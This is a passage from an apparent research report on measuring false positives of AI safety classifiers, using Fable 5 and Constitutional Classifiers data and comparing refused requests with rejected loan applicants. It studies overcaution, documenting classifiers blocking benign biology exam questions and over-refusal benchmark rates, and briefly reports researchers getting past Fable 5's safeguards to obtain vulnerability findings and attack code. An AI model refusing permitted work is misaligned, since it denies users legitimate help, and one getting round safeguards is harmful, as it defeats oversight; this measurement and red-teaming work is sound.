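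Experts have limited time to label a refused request because developers keep their records for a limited time. Users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. A reviewer who finds a puzzling case after that may be unable to look up the rest of the conversation.

### Judging an answer that nobody receives

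A request that looks alarming can still get a harmless answer, so a developer may also want to label the model's answers. To do this, the developer runs each sampled request through the model on an internal system with the classifier switched off, stores the draft answer securely and has it graded. The developer can then estimate the share of refusals that withheld a harmful answer. Fable 5's classifiers screen a prompt before the model sees it, so refused requests have no existing drafts and the developer would have to generate them.

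In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) automatically graded the answers that jailbreak attempts produced. They first asked a model without safety training dangerous questions, and an AI system turned its answers into a checklist of the details a harmful answer would contain. A second system put any disguised text in the jailbreak answers into plain English, and a grader compared those answers with the checklist. In the later tests, an answer counted as harmful only if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in the answers from the model without safety training, including at least two harmful ones, and further AI checks confirmed that it answered the question and was not a refusal.

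An answer therefore counted as harmless if these checks disagreed about it. That is a reasonable default for deciding whether an attack succeeded. But a developer that wants to know which refusals it could safely lift should treat a disputed draft as harmful until an expert has read it.

The main source of error is the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that their checklists had trouble separating ordinary knowledge from information someone could act on, and that participants raised their scores by getting the model to write at length. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, reports that in a public demonstration the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one of the eight questions. Rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of all results, but the refusals were concentrated in one topic. A developer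 that dropped ungraded drafts from its sample would therefore under-represent the topics the grader is most likely to refuse.

Using two judges exposes some of these errors. Jordan used two models as judges, neither from the company that made the tested model, and counted a reply as compliance only if both labelled it that way. In a check on 100 replies, chosen mostly from the kinds that judges find hardest, the two disagreed on 11. A human reader agreed with them on 81 of the other 89. In seven of the remaining eight, the judges had labelled the reply a refusal or a partial answer and the human had labelled it compliance. The judges had to decide only whether the model had done what the user asked. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon is probably harder.

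The table of sample sizes applies here too, but the developer should count requests rather than drafts. If it generates k drafts for each request and their labels have a correlation of ρ, each request is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With four drafts and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Extra drafts are still useful for finding requests that only sometimes produce a harmful answer.

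### Running a classifier silently

A developer can have a new classifier score live traffic while the old one continues to make the decisions. This mostly takes computing time, since nobody reads the traffic. The developer can then estimate how often the new classifier would refuse, but not how often it would be right.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor to Sharma and colleagues' system in this way, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system has two stages. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, about one in every 110 that the probe had sent on.

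The older figure of 0.38 percentage points came from a much smaller test. Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and compared how often the model refused with and without the classifiers. It refused in 19 more conversations with them, a difference that Anthropic's blog post describes as not statistically significant. A sample of that size is too small to measure a rate of 0.05%, since it would contain only two or three refusals. Measuring such a rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 192,000 queries.

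Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The first is the increase in the share of conversations refused, beyond those the model already refused on its own, with classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. The second is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, with classifiers that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also give a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but took far more compute to run.

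The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure refusals, not false positives. The refusal rate is the share of all requests that are refused, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused. Suppose a classifier refuses 500 of a million queries. If all 500 were attempts to build weapons, the false-positive rate is zero, and if all 500 were homework, it is about 0.05%. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the refusal rate is in practice an upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't measure what share of the refusals were mistakes, which could be anything from none to all of them. Anthropic's post calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused, which includes harmful ones.

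A low average refusal rate can also hide heavy blocking in one field, as it did at Fable 5's launch. If 1,000 of the million queries were about virology and all 500 refusals fell on them, the classifier would refuse half of the virology queries.

Silent running works best for a classifier that is stricter than the live one. Cunningham and colleagues' system judges the model's answer together with the question, and its probe reads the activations of the model it protects. When the live classifier blocks a request before the model sees it, the model produces no answer or activations. A looser classifier would differ from the live one on exactly those requests, so the developer would first have to generate undelivered drafts for them.

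Replacing one classifier with another changes the outcome only for requests on which the two disagree. The developer can therefore have experts review a random sample of those requests to estimate how many false positives the new classifier would remove and how many additional harmful requests it would let through.

### The August 2026 retraining

Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier shows what a developer can achieve without serving refused requests, and how much a fall in refusals doesn't measure. The company revised the classifier's rules with comments from experts, made new training data based on the revised rules, then retrained the classifier and tested it.

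Sharma and colleagues describe how to turn rules into training data. A model without safety training writes requests for each category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these texts, wrap some of them in known jailbreaks, and add harmless material from contractors rather than from users' conversations. A classifier trained on this data learns from the rules and invented cases, so it needs no labels for real refused requests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic might produce better classifiers.

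Anthropic expected the resulting fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks to be largest for everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic published much less about the harmful requests that the new classifier might miss. It stated that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gave no rate of missed requests before or after the change. The 85% fall in fallbacks could therefore mean that the classifier became better at telling homework from weapons work, or that it became more lenient. Anthropic attributes the fall to better discrimination, and the rewritten rules make that plausible, but the fall alone can't confirm it.

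Suppose the old classifier refused 1,000 biology requests and the new one refuses 150 of them. If experts read 300 of the 850 released requests and found none harmful, the harmful share would probably be below 1%. That still allows for eight harmful requests among the 850, which may be too many for biological weapons. A developer can also test the classifier on known attacks and publish the result, as Sharma and colleagues did in 2025. They reported that their guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Such a figure depends on which attacks the testers thought of, but publishing it for both versions of the biology classifier would have shown whether retraining made the classifier easier to get past.

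### Prompts written to be benign

The easiest method is to send the classifier prompts written to be harmless and count how many it refuses. Because every prompt is already labelled, this gives a false-positive rate, which outsiders can also measure. However, the rate is specific to those prompts, which may differ greatly from what users ask.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from Fable 5's launch in June 2026, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. With 15 of 15 blocked, the true block rate for similar biology questions was probably above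 78%. The overall 36% means little because it depends on how many questions came from each subject.

Whether those blocks were errors depends on the definition of a false positive. There was no reason for the written policy to forbid a question about natural selection in giraffes, so the blocks are false positives in the sense used here. In August, Anthropic also counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. But in a later document on Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", and it had intended to block nearly all biology at the launch. A developer that compares false-positive rates over time has to use one definition throughout.

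Larger sets of benign prompts exist because ordinary safety training also makes models refuse too much. Jordan ran ten public sets, totalling 7,664 prompts, and used the technical information returned with each reply to separate classifier blocks from refusals the model wrote itself. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused another 790. A test that checked only whether the user got an answer would have attributed about half of the refusals to the wrong part of the system.

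| Prompt set | Benchmark's label | Stopped by Opus 5's classifier | Refused by Opus 5 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Benign | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Benign | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | Benign | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 34.6% | 59.7% |

Whether a refusal came from the classifier or the model determines what the developer should fix. On OR-Bench-Hard, nearly three quarters of the refusals came from the classifier, so retraining the model would have little effect there. On FalseReject, slightly more than half came from the model. Older sets such as XSTest are no longer very informative, since each of the six models in this part of the study refused less than 3% of its prompts. Of the classifier's 794 blocks, 517 were on prompts that the benchmarks label benign. That share would be a poor estimate for live traffic, because the benchmarks' harmless prompts were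 chosen to look dangerous.

A ready-made label doesn't show whether the people who wrote it disagreed. One set, PHTest, reduces this problem by keeping controversial prompts separate from benign ones. Opus 5's classifier stopped 12.4% of the controversial prompts and 3.3% of the benign ones. Counting the controversial prompts as benign would have doubled the false-positive rate to about 6.6%, without any change in the classifier.

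Developers also use such sets to choose a classifier's threshold, after which a good score on the same set proves little. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping extra refusals below fixed limits on OR-Bench and on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older design and one of the intermediate ones to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older design refused 0.073% and the intermediate one 0.038%.

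### Estimating correctness without reading the content

Contracts and privacy rules can forbid a developer's staff to read customers' requests at all, which rules out expert review. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, a study from Microsoft, propose having a second model estimate whether each decision by the classifier was right. For a text x with the correct label y and the classifier's decision ŷ, it estimates

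P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ).

The second model learns from labelled public data that people may read, and then works on private data that they may not. To imitate this, the researchers used 13 public data sets and held out each in turn. The weakest of the three classifiers they tested was right in 58% of cases on average, and the best estimator's judgements of whether that classifier was right were correct in 84%. For the strongest classifier, the figures were 69% and 83%. Assuming that every decision was correct would have scored only 58% and 69%.

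In those tests a model still read the text. Faulkner and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which no person or model reads the text, and the estimator receives only a noisy string of bits computed from it. This improved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and made it slightly worse for one classifier.

Even the best-calibrated estimator's probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, so a developer could not simply average them to get its false-positive share. The estimates were better at ranking decisions. When the researchers kept only the 24% to 36% of decisions that an estimator rated most reliable, the error rate was at most 10%, compared with an error rate of 33% to 44% across all decisions. They conclude that CorrectGuard is a tool for ranking decisions and not necessarily a reliable measure of a classifier's overall accuracy. It may also be weaker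 on refused requests than these figures suggest. The three classifiers missed about half of the harmful inputs but wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of the benign ones, so most of the errors the estimators had to detect were missed attacks.

If experts are allowed to read some of the refused requests, a ranking can help decide which ones. Suppose a classifier has refused 10,000 requests and an estimator marks 1,000 of them as doubtful. Experts read 400 random requests from the doubtful group and find 320 false positives, then read 400 random requests from the other 9,000 and find 80. Each request read in the first group represents 2.5 requests and each in the second represents 22.5, so the estimate is 800 + 1,800 = 2,600 false positives, or 26%. As with Stripe's payments, these weights keep the estimate correct on average even if the ranking is bad. The experts have also found 400 false positives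 to use in retraining, whereas reading 800 requests drawn at random from all 10,000 would have found about 208. But the estimated share of false positives is slightly less certain, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.6, because each request read in the larger group represents so many others.

### Comparison with reject inference

Like reject inference, all these methods try to learn about rejected cases without accepting them, but expert review has much better evidence. An expert who reads a random sample of refused requests observes the missing policy labels, while a lender can only infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The result doesn't depend on why the classifier refused, so outcomes that are missing not at random are not a problem, provided that the experts see everything the classifier saw. Monedo had to approve loans at random to find out which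 of its estimates were accurate, but a developer can get an equivalent check on its policy labels by having experts read the sample.

The more a developer relies on automatic labels, the closer its method comes to reject inference. CorrectGuard learns from labelled cases and extrapolates to unlabelled cases of a different kind, so its percentages go wrong for the same reason a scorecard's do. A grader built from the same rules and training data as the classifier may also repeat the classifier's mistakes, as in self-learning. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers scored jailbreak attempts more similarly than a classifier and a probe did. A grader that works differently from the classifier is therefore a better check, and a random sample read by experts is better still.

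Even a thorough review of refused requests provides no information about harmful requests that the classifier allowed. If one answered request in 100,000 is harmful, experts would have to read about 100,000 answered requests to find one. The refused requests also come only from people who still ask. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June would be missing from a sample drawn in July, although they might return if the classifier became more lenient. Lenders have the same problem with people who never apply because they expect to be rejected.

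An undelivered draft also ends the conversation where a real user would reply. The developer could have another model play the user and continue, but its reply would be a guess about how a refused person would have behaved, much like a lender's guess about whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The developer would have to deliver the first answer to see the user's real follow-up question.

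## Harm limits on which requests can be randomised

Answering a refused request can harm people who have never used the model. A lender that accepts applicants at random rarely faces this problem, because it mostly risks its own money. For an AI developer, the possible harm to others determines which refused requests it can include in a random draw.

### Losses with and without a ceiling

The most a lender can lose on a loan is the principal. To estimate what better scorecards are worth, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. The lender earns $65 if the borrower repays in full, loses $155 if it recovers half of what the borrower owes, and loses $375 if the borrower repays nothing. At $375 each, Monedo's 1,967 random approvals could have cost at most about $738,000 in principal. A lender can calculate this maximum before making any loans and decide whether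 it can afford it.

Random approval can also harm the borrower. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) warn in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* that it may be unethical in lending, hiring and disease screening, because the people approved can end up with poor credit, an insecure job or unnecessary medical tests. In each case, though, the harm falls mainly on the person selected.

Bail is closer to AI than lending is, since a released defendant may hurt a stranger. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers have studied bail without randomising release. The researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones, as one can with loan officers. Because they studied releases that judges had already ordered, they exposed nobody to additional risk.

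An AI model's worst answer could hurt far more people than one defendant could. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This could happen if a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law's figures are minimums, and an engineered epidemic could do much more harm. The developer cannot cap that harm in advance the way a lender caps its loss by choosing the principal.

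If there is no ceiling on the loss from an answer, a trial that goes well can greatly underestimate the average loss. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 leads to a $1,000 fraud and one in 10 billion leads to a $100 billion epidemic. The average cost per answer is then 10 cents from fraud and $10 from epidemics. A trial of a million answers would produce about 100 frauds and almost certainly no epidemic, so the developer would estimate the cost at 10 cents per answer, about 1% of the true figure. If each answer were worth $1 to the user, answering would look worthwhile but would lose about $9 per answer on average.

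The same difficulty affects Wei's theoretical result that a lender should keep accepting a few risky applicants forever if it values all future profits equally. In Wei's model every default costs the same finite amount, but later gains cannot make up for a loss from which a society does not recover.

### How many answers a test would need

The following calculation is this report's own, though its parts are standard. Let b be the benefit of one answer, L the size of the harm it might contribute to, and p the chance that the harm occurs because of the answer. Serving the request is worthwhile on average if b is greater than p × L, which means

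p < b / L.

The break-even repayment rate in Wei's model has the same role and can reflect the borrower's gains and losses as well as the lender's. A developer would also have to include everyone else's gains and losses.

Suppose the developer does not know p and serves n requests to find out. The chance that none of them leads to harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3. If no harm occurs, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, the same limit as in expert review. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show that p is below b/L, the developer needs 3/n to be no greater than b/L, so

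n ≥ 3L / b.

If p is exactly at the threshold, the expected number of harms during the test is n × p = (3L / b) × (b / L) = 3.

| | $375 loan | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all goes well (b) | $65 | $1 |
| Size of the harm (L) | $440 | $1 billion |
| Break-even chance of harm (b/L) | 14.8% | One in a billion |
| Cases needed without any harm (3L/b) | About 20 | 3 billion |
| Harms expected if p is at break-even | 3 | 3 |
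| Cost of those harms (3L) | $1,320 | $3 billion |

For the loan, L is $440 because a default costs the lender the $65 in interest as well as the principal. The rule of three is slightly off for a sample as small as twenty loans, and the exact answer is 19. A real lender also wouldn't wait for a run of loans without defaults, because defaults are common enough to count directly.

The developer would need 3 billion answers without a disaster, which would take about 820 years at 10,000 answers a day. If the risk were exactly at break-even, 3 billion answers would bring $3 billion in benefits to users and $3 billion in expected damage to other people.

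A higher value of b shortens the test but does not make it safer. If each answer were worth $1,000, the developer would need only 3 million answers but would still expect three disasters at break-even, because 3L does not depend on b. A lender can easily afford three defaults, but nobody should plan a test that might need three catastrophes to produce a result.

Requests that are safe enough to serve would also often fail the test. At break-even, the chance of passing the test by causing no harm is only 5%. For a 90% chance of passing, p would have to be about 28 times lower than break-even, and the test would still carry a one in ten chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

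All this assumes that the developer learns of every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly its investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. The absence of reports means much more if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did. If the developer detects only a share d of the harms, the upper limit on p rises from 3/n to

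3 / (d × n).

Investigators might never trace a billion-dollar disaster to an answer from a particular model, even though the disaster itself would be noticed. If they could trace half of such disasters, the test would need 6 billion answers, and six disasters would be expected at break-even. The delay between an answer and an attack weakens the evidence further, since answers given last week have had little time to lead to harm. The formula also treats answers as independent, although one person could assemble a dangerous plan from many of them.

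### When the developer already knows the risk is low

The rule of three leaves out everything the developer knew before the test. Few people want to build a biological weapon, and fewer still have the skill and equipment to do it. Perhaps only one answer in a trillion to some kinds of biology question would contribute to a disaster, which is far below one in a billion. Answering those questions would then be worthwhile.

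This reply is sound, but it supports answering all those questions, which makes the random test unnecessary. If the developer's prior knowledge is worth as much as a billion harmless answers, another 10,000 would lower its estimate of p by only about 0.001%. If that knowledge is worth much less, 10,000 harmless answers cannot make up the difference.

Developers have better ways to learn about p, such as comparing an answer with what people can already get elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating an attack on one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic could therefore establish that an attacker would have gained little from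 Fable's help, without serving more answers to the public.

When Anthropic assessed Fable 5 in biology, it found that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. The comparison is least reassuring for requests for such capabilities, because the possible harm is largest and the developer has the least evidence that p is low.

### The cost of refusing

Refusals can also lead to deaths. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 could help a researcher develop a new treatment, but in August 2026 the model's safeguards still made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. If a treatment arrives a year late because of refusals, nobody attributes the deaths in the meantime to the safety classifier. A value of $1 per answer may be far too low for a scientist, and the true value is as hard to measure as p.

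Permanent refusals can also hide their own downsides, a problem Chien and colleagues call "censoring". In one of their simulations, a model rejected everyone in a group that made up 15% of the population for the entire run. Its AUC was 0.811 on the data it had collected but only 0.660 on the whole population. Chien and colleagues note that a similar trap in lending affects about 26 million Americans, who cannot get credit because they have no credit history.

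An AI developer might wrongly refuse toxicologists for years, although expert review could reveal the mistake without the developer fulfilling their requests. The developer also has to measure b against the answer a refused user gets from the weaker model, and that answer is often good enough.

Where b is high, the developer should look for people who would benefit greatly and pose little risk. A lottery does not select for these people, but checking credentials does, at least roughly, as in Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists. Chien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about loans. They prefer "recourse", which means telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted, provided the change would also improve the true outcome. They suggest adding randomisation when it is unclear which changes would do that. For AI requests, proof that a user works in a vaccine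 laboratory gives the developer relevant information, whereas telling users which words triggered the classifier would mostly teach attackers to avoid those words.

### What the calculation does not cover

The need for billions of answers applies only to consequence labels, since policy labels and output labels do not require serving the request.

A developer might also serve refused requests to learn about something common, such as what users ask next. A few hundred answers could be enough for that. But each answer would still carry the risk p, which such a small trial cannot measure. The expected harm of the whole trial is

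n × p × L,

so the developer has to set limits on p and L before it starts. Take a trial of 1,000 requests in which it is confident that p is at most one in 1,000. If the worst plausible result of an answer is a $10,000 fraud, the expected harm is at most $10,000, and the developer could set that money aside for victims. If the worst result is a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm could be as high as $1 billion. Confidence in a very small p is hard to justify, so the developer should choose requests mainly by the worst harm an answer could do.

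### Consent from users and from everyone else

The South African loan applicants did not know that a computer draw had helped decide their cases. To avoid biased responses, Karlan and Zinman kept this from them even during the follow-up survey, and told the survey firm only that the names came from a consumer database. The loans were large for the borrowers, with a median of $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

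This secrecy is easier to defend because the applicants had asked for a loan, they got the lender's standard terms, and the draw could only turn a rejection into an approval. The researchers also found no effect on credit scores after 15 to 27 months, although people selected for approval were more likely to have a score at all. They could not have been certain of this in advance, and some borrowers surely regretted the loan.

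A user whose refused request is let through at random has also asked for the answer. The developer would probably rely on its terms of service for consent, as most online companies do when they experiment. In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) consider this weak consent because most people never read the terms. Their example is a week-long Facebook experiment, published in 2014, that showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones to see whether their own posts changed. The users did not know they were taking part and could not opt out. Polonioli and colleagues argue that informed consent should be a priority when a company changes hidden algorithms, since users cannot detect the change, and a random exception to a safety classifier is such a change.

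The developer could announce that it answers a small share of the requests it would normally refuse, without revealing which ones, though this would encourage repeated attempts. It could instead ask for volunteers, who would give better consent but might differ from other refused users, and some might have bad intentions.

Neither approach obtains consent from the people an answer might harm. The target of a scam, for example, has not agreed to any terms of service and may never have heard of the model. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* sets out 16 conditions for introducing technologies whose risks are still unknown, and replaces individual consent with approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". Because a majority could still impose unacceptable risks on a few people, other conditions require that experimental subjects be able to withdraw and that harm be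 reversible or, if that is impossible, compensated.

A draw that includes catastrophic topics cannot meet these conditions, because the developer cannot take back an answer once someone has copied it and a bystander cannot withdraw from an epidemic. A draw limited to requests whose worst result is a small fraud might meet them, since the developer can stop it at any time and repay the victims. Experimenters must also first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, which rules out serving requests just to get policy labels.

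The framework omits a ratio of benefits to risks because people seldom know either well enough when a technology is new. The same concern applies to b/L, so the formula is better for identifying tests that could never work than for showing that a particular answer is worth serving.

### Serving what the classifier flagged

When a random draw lets a flagged request through, the developer has chosen to answer it, unlike when a jailbreak gets past a classifier meant to stop it. The developer's logs would contain the warning, the random number and the decision to override the warning. If someone were injured, a court would probably ask whether the developer could have foreseen the injury.

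The developer could reasonably defend answering requests in the safety margin, because it believes they are probably benign even though it blocks them. The defence would be stronger if experts had already reviewed a sample of similar requests and found them harmless. It would fail for requests the developer considered dangerous.

California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California sets no substantive safety standard that a model must meet before release. California's SB 53 does not specifically mention random exceptions to a classifier.

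The law could still apply to them indirectly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework commits the developer to blocking certain requests with classifiers, answering a random share of those requests could be a violation. To avoid that, the developer would have to revise the framework, and it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

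SB 53 does not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that includes Fable 5. A textbook would qualify, but evidence that other chatbots give the same answer, like Anthropic's comparison after the Amazon report, would not be enough by itself.

The penalty is also small compared with the harm. A developer that considered only the fine would set L at $1 million, a thousandth of the property damage at which the law treats a risk as catastrophic. Lawsuits could cost the developer much more, but it can't pay out more than it owns. Its loss is therefore limited, like the lender's, even though the public's loss has no limit.

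### Whether a lottery is fair

Suppose two biologists ask Fable 5 the same question and both requests would normally be refused. The random draw gives one of them Fable's answer and the other the weaker model's. The draw doesn't make the second biologist worse off, because without it neither would have received Fable's answer. The second biologist still has grounds for complaint if only chance separates the two.

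Polonioli and colleagues consider random assignment a fair way to distribute an experiment's risks and benefits between individuals. They think it stops being fair once there is clear evidence that one option leads to better outcomes. A developer with enough evidence to justify answering a type of refused request should therefore answer it for everyone, even if randomising would still produce useful data.

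The acceptance probability can vary between people if the difference reflects risk. In South Africa, applicants with better credit scores had twice the chance of approval. Some people should be left out. Polonioli and colleagues want companies to screen vulnerable people out of experiments. A request that suggests the user may harm themselves clearly should not be randomised.

### Four tiers of refused requests

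Anthropic describes cybersecurity requests as benign, inside the safety margin, ambiguous or harmful. A developer planning a random draw would also have to consider the worst harm an answer could do. The table shows one possible way to combine a request's category with that harm.

| Tier | Example | Acceptance probability | How the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Making a pathogen more dangerous, or building a chain of software exploits | Zero | Expert review and secure drafts |
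| Ambiguous | Professional virology, or searching software for vulnerabilities | Zero | Expert review, and separate access for verified professionals |
| Borderline | Routine debugging that a cybersecurity classifier has flagged | Small but above zero | Expert review first, then a random draw |
| Clearly allowed | Understanding an ordinary lab result | No draw needed | Correcting the classifier and answering everyone |

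The catastrophic tier corresponds to the "egregious" loan applications in South Africa, which had no chance of approval. It should include any request where a single answer could contribute to a disaster, however innocent the requester seems. The results of the draw would then apply only to borderline requests.

Routine debugging requests could realistically be included in the random draw. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more benign coding requests. Suspected distillation is an even closer match to lending. If a rival is collecting Fable's answers to train its own model, the loss from one more answer on a harmless subject falls mostly on Anthropic, which can decide whether to accept it.

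The tiers protect people only if the developer sorts requests correctly, and attackers will try to make dangerous requests look borderline. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 refused requests belong in the catastrophic tier and the sorting system misplaces 1% of them. Twenty dangerous requests would then enter the draw. If each had a 1% chance of being accepted, the chance of answering at least one would be about 18%. The developer can lower that chance by putting every doubtful case in a tier with zero acceptance probability and having an expert check each selected request and its draft answer before delivery.

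### Who should draw the lines

The developer knows its models and its refused requests better than anyone else, but it gains from answering more of those requests and would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Its managers would be deciding how much to risk strangers' lives, whereas a lender's managers can decide how much of their own company's money to risk.

Companies, unlike universities, do not have to submit their experiments to an ethics board. Some, including Microsoft and Meta, have set up their own boards, but Polonioli and colleagues question how independent these can be. Facebook's internal board approved the experiment on users' news feeds. An outside board would be more independent, but such boards are often slow, and a study that Polonioli and colleagues cite found that only 6% had adequate tools for judging internet research.

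Government could take on part of the task. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that California, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. These proposals are not yet law. California has already passed a law creating government-approved auditors, but Moses notes that developers do not have to use them. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 2027. If a developer is sued, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.

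It would be most sensible for a public authority to define the catastrophic tier, which developers could enlarge but not reduce. The developer would propose the borderline categories, and independent reviewers with access to real refused requests would approve them before the first random draw. Until such an authority exists, a developer covered by SB 53 could publish its tiers in its safety framework, and the law would then require it to keep to them.

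## Running a limited trial on borderline requests

No AI developer appears to have reported randomly answering requests it would otherwise refuse. The closest published practice is in social media. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, the company leaves a small subset of rule-breaking content in place for up to 28 days before acting on it, to measure the effect of its enforcement. It never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery.

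An AI developer could adopt the exclusion of severe cases but not the time limit. Meta can remove a post after four weeks, but a user who has copied an answer keeps it. A trial with refused requests therefore needs most of its checks before the user receives the answer.

### The protocol

The developer sorts its refusals into tiers, reviews samples from each tier, and sets the acceptance probabilities and a stopping rule. It then answers the selected requests, reviews the finished conversations, weights the results and decides whether to move the threshold.

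For cybersecurity, the developer could start from the four categories of use that Anthropic published for Fable 5. It would exclude prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs, and Anthropic regards any block on them as a likely false positive. Benign requests that only just crossed the threshold belong in the borderline tier. Low-risk dual uses, such as testing an encryption protocol for research, could form a middle tier with a much lower acceptance probability, because they usually get higher classifier scores but the worst plausible result is still limited.

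All searches for software vulnerabilities should stay in the tier excluded from the draw. Anthropic's low-risk list includes finding a vulnerability that other models or tools could also find, but nobody knows whether they could until the model has found it.

Before the draw starts, experts read a few hundred random requests from each tier, along with undelivered draft answers, and exclude any topic that looks riskier than expected. During the trial, they check each selected request and its draft before delivery. A trial that serves 1,060 requests in 30 days needs about 35 checks a day, so reviewers on shift could finish most of them within minutes. Some users will leave before the answer arrives, and the developer should record how many.

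If a reviewer stops a selected request, the developer loses only the rest of the conversation. It still has the request's policy label and can include it in the results. The South African lender was worse off when its branch staff turned down a selected applicant, because it then had no outcome at all.

The trial ends on a fixed date or after a fixed number of answers, whatever the results, because a developer that checked daily and stopped once the benign share looked high enough would tend to overestimate it. The trial also pauses early if the served requests are worse than expected. Suppose the developer believes that at most 5% of borderline requests break the policy. It could serve them in batches of 100 and pause if 11 or more in a batch break it. If the true rate is 20%, a batch has about a 99% chance of triggering a pause. If the true rate is 5%, the chance is about 1% per batch and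 about 11% over ten batches, which is acceptable because a needless pause only delays the trial.

After each conversation ends, reviewers read all of it and relabel it without seeing the first label. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives, so the reviewers would have to finish within that time.

### An invented case with 100,000 refusals

Suppose a developer refused 100,000 requests, each from a different account, and excluded 20,000 of them. The table shows what happened to the rest. Reviewers stopped none of the selected requests. "Benign" means the written policy allows the request, given the whole conversation.

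| Tier | Refused | Acceptance probability | Served | Judged benign | Weight | Estimated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 50,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 47,500 |
| Middling | 30,000 | 0.002 | 60 | 42 | 500 | 21,000 |
| Excluded | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | No record | None | Unknown |

With inverse-probability weights, the estimate is 68,500 benign requests out of 80,000, or 86%. Its standard error, in requests, is

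√( 50,000² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 30,000² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 60 ) ≈ 1,808.

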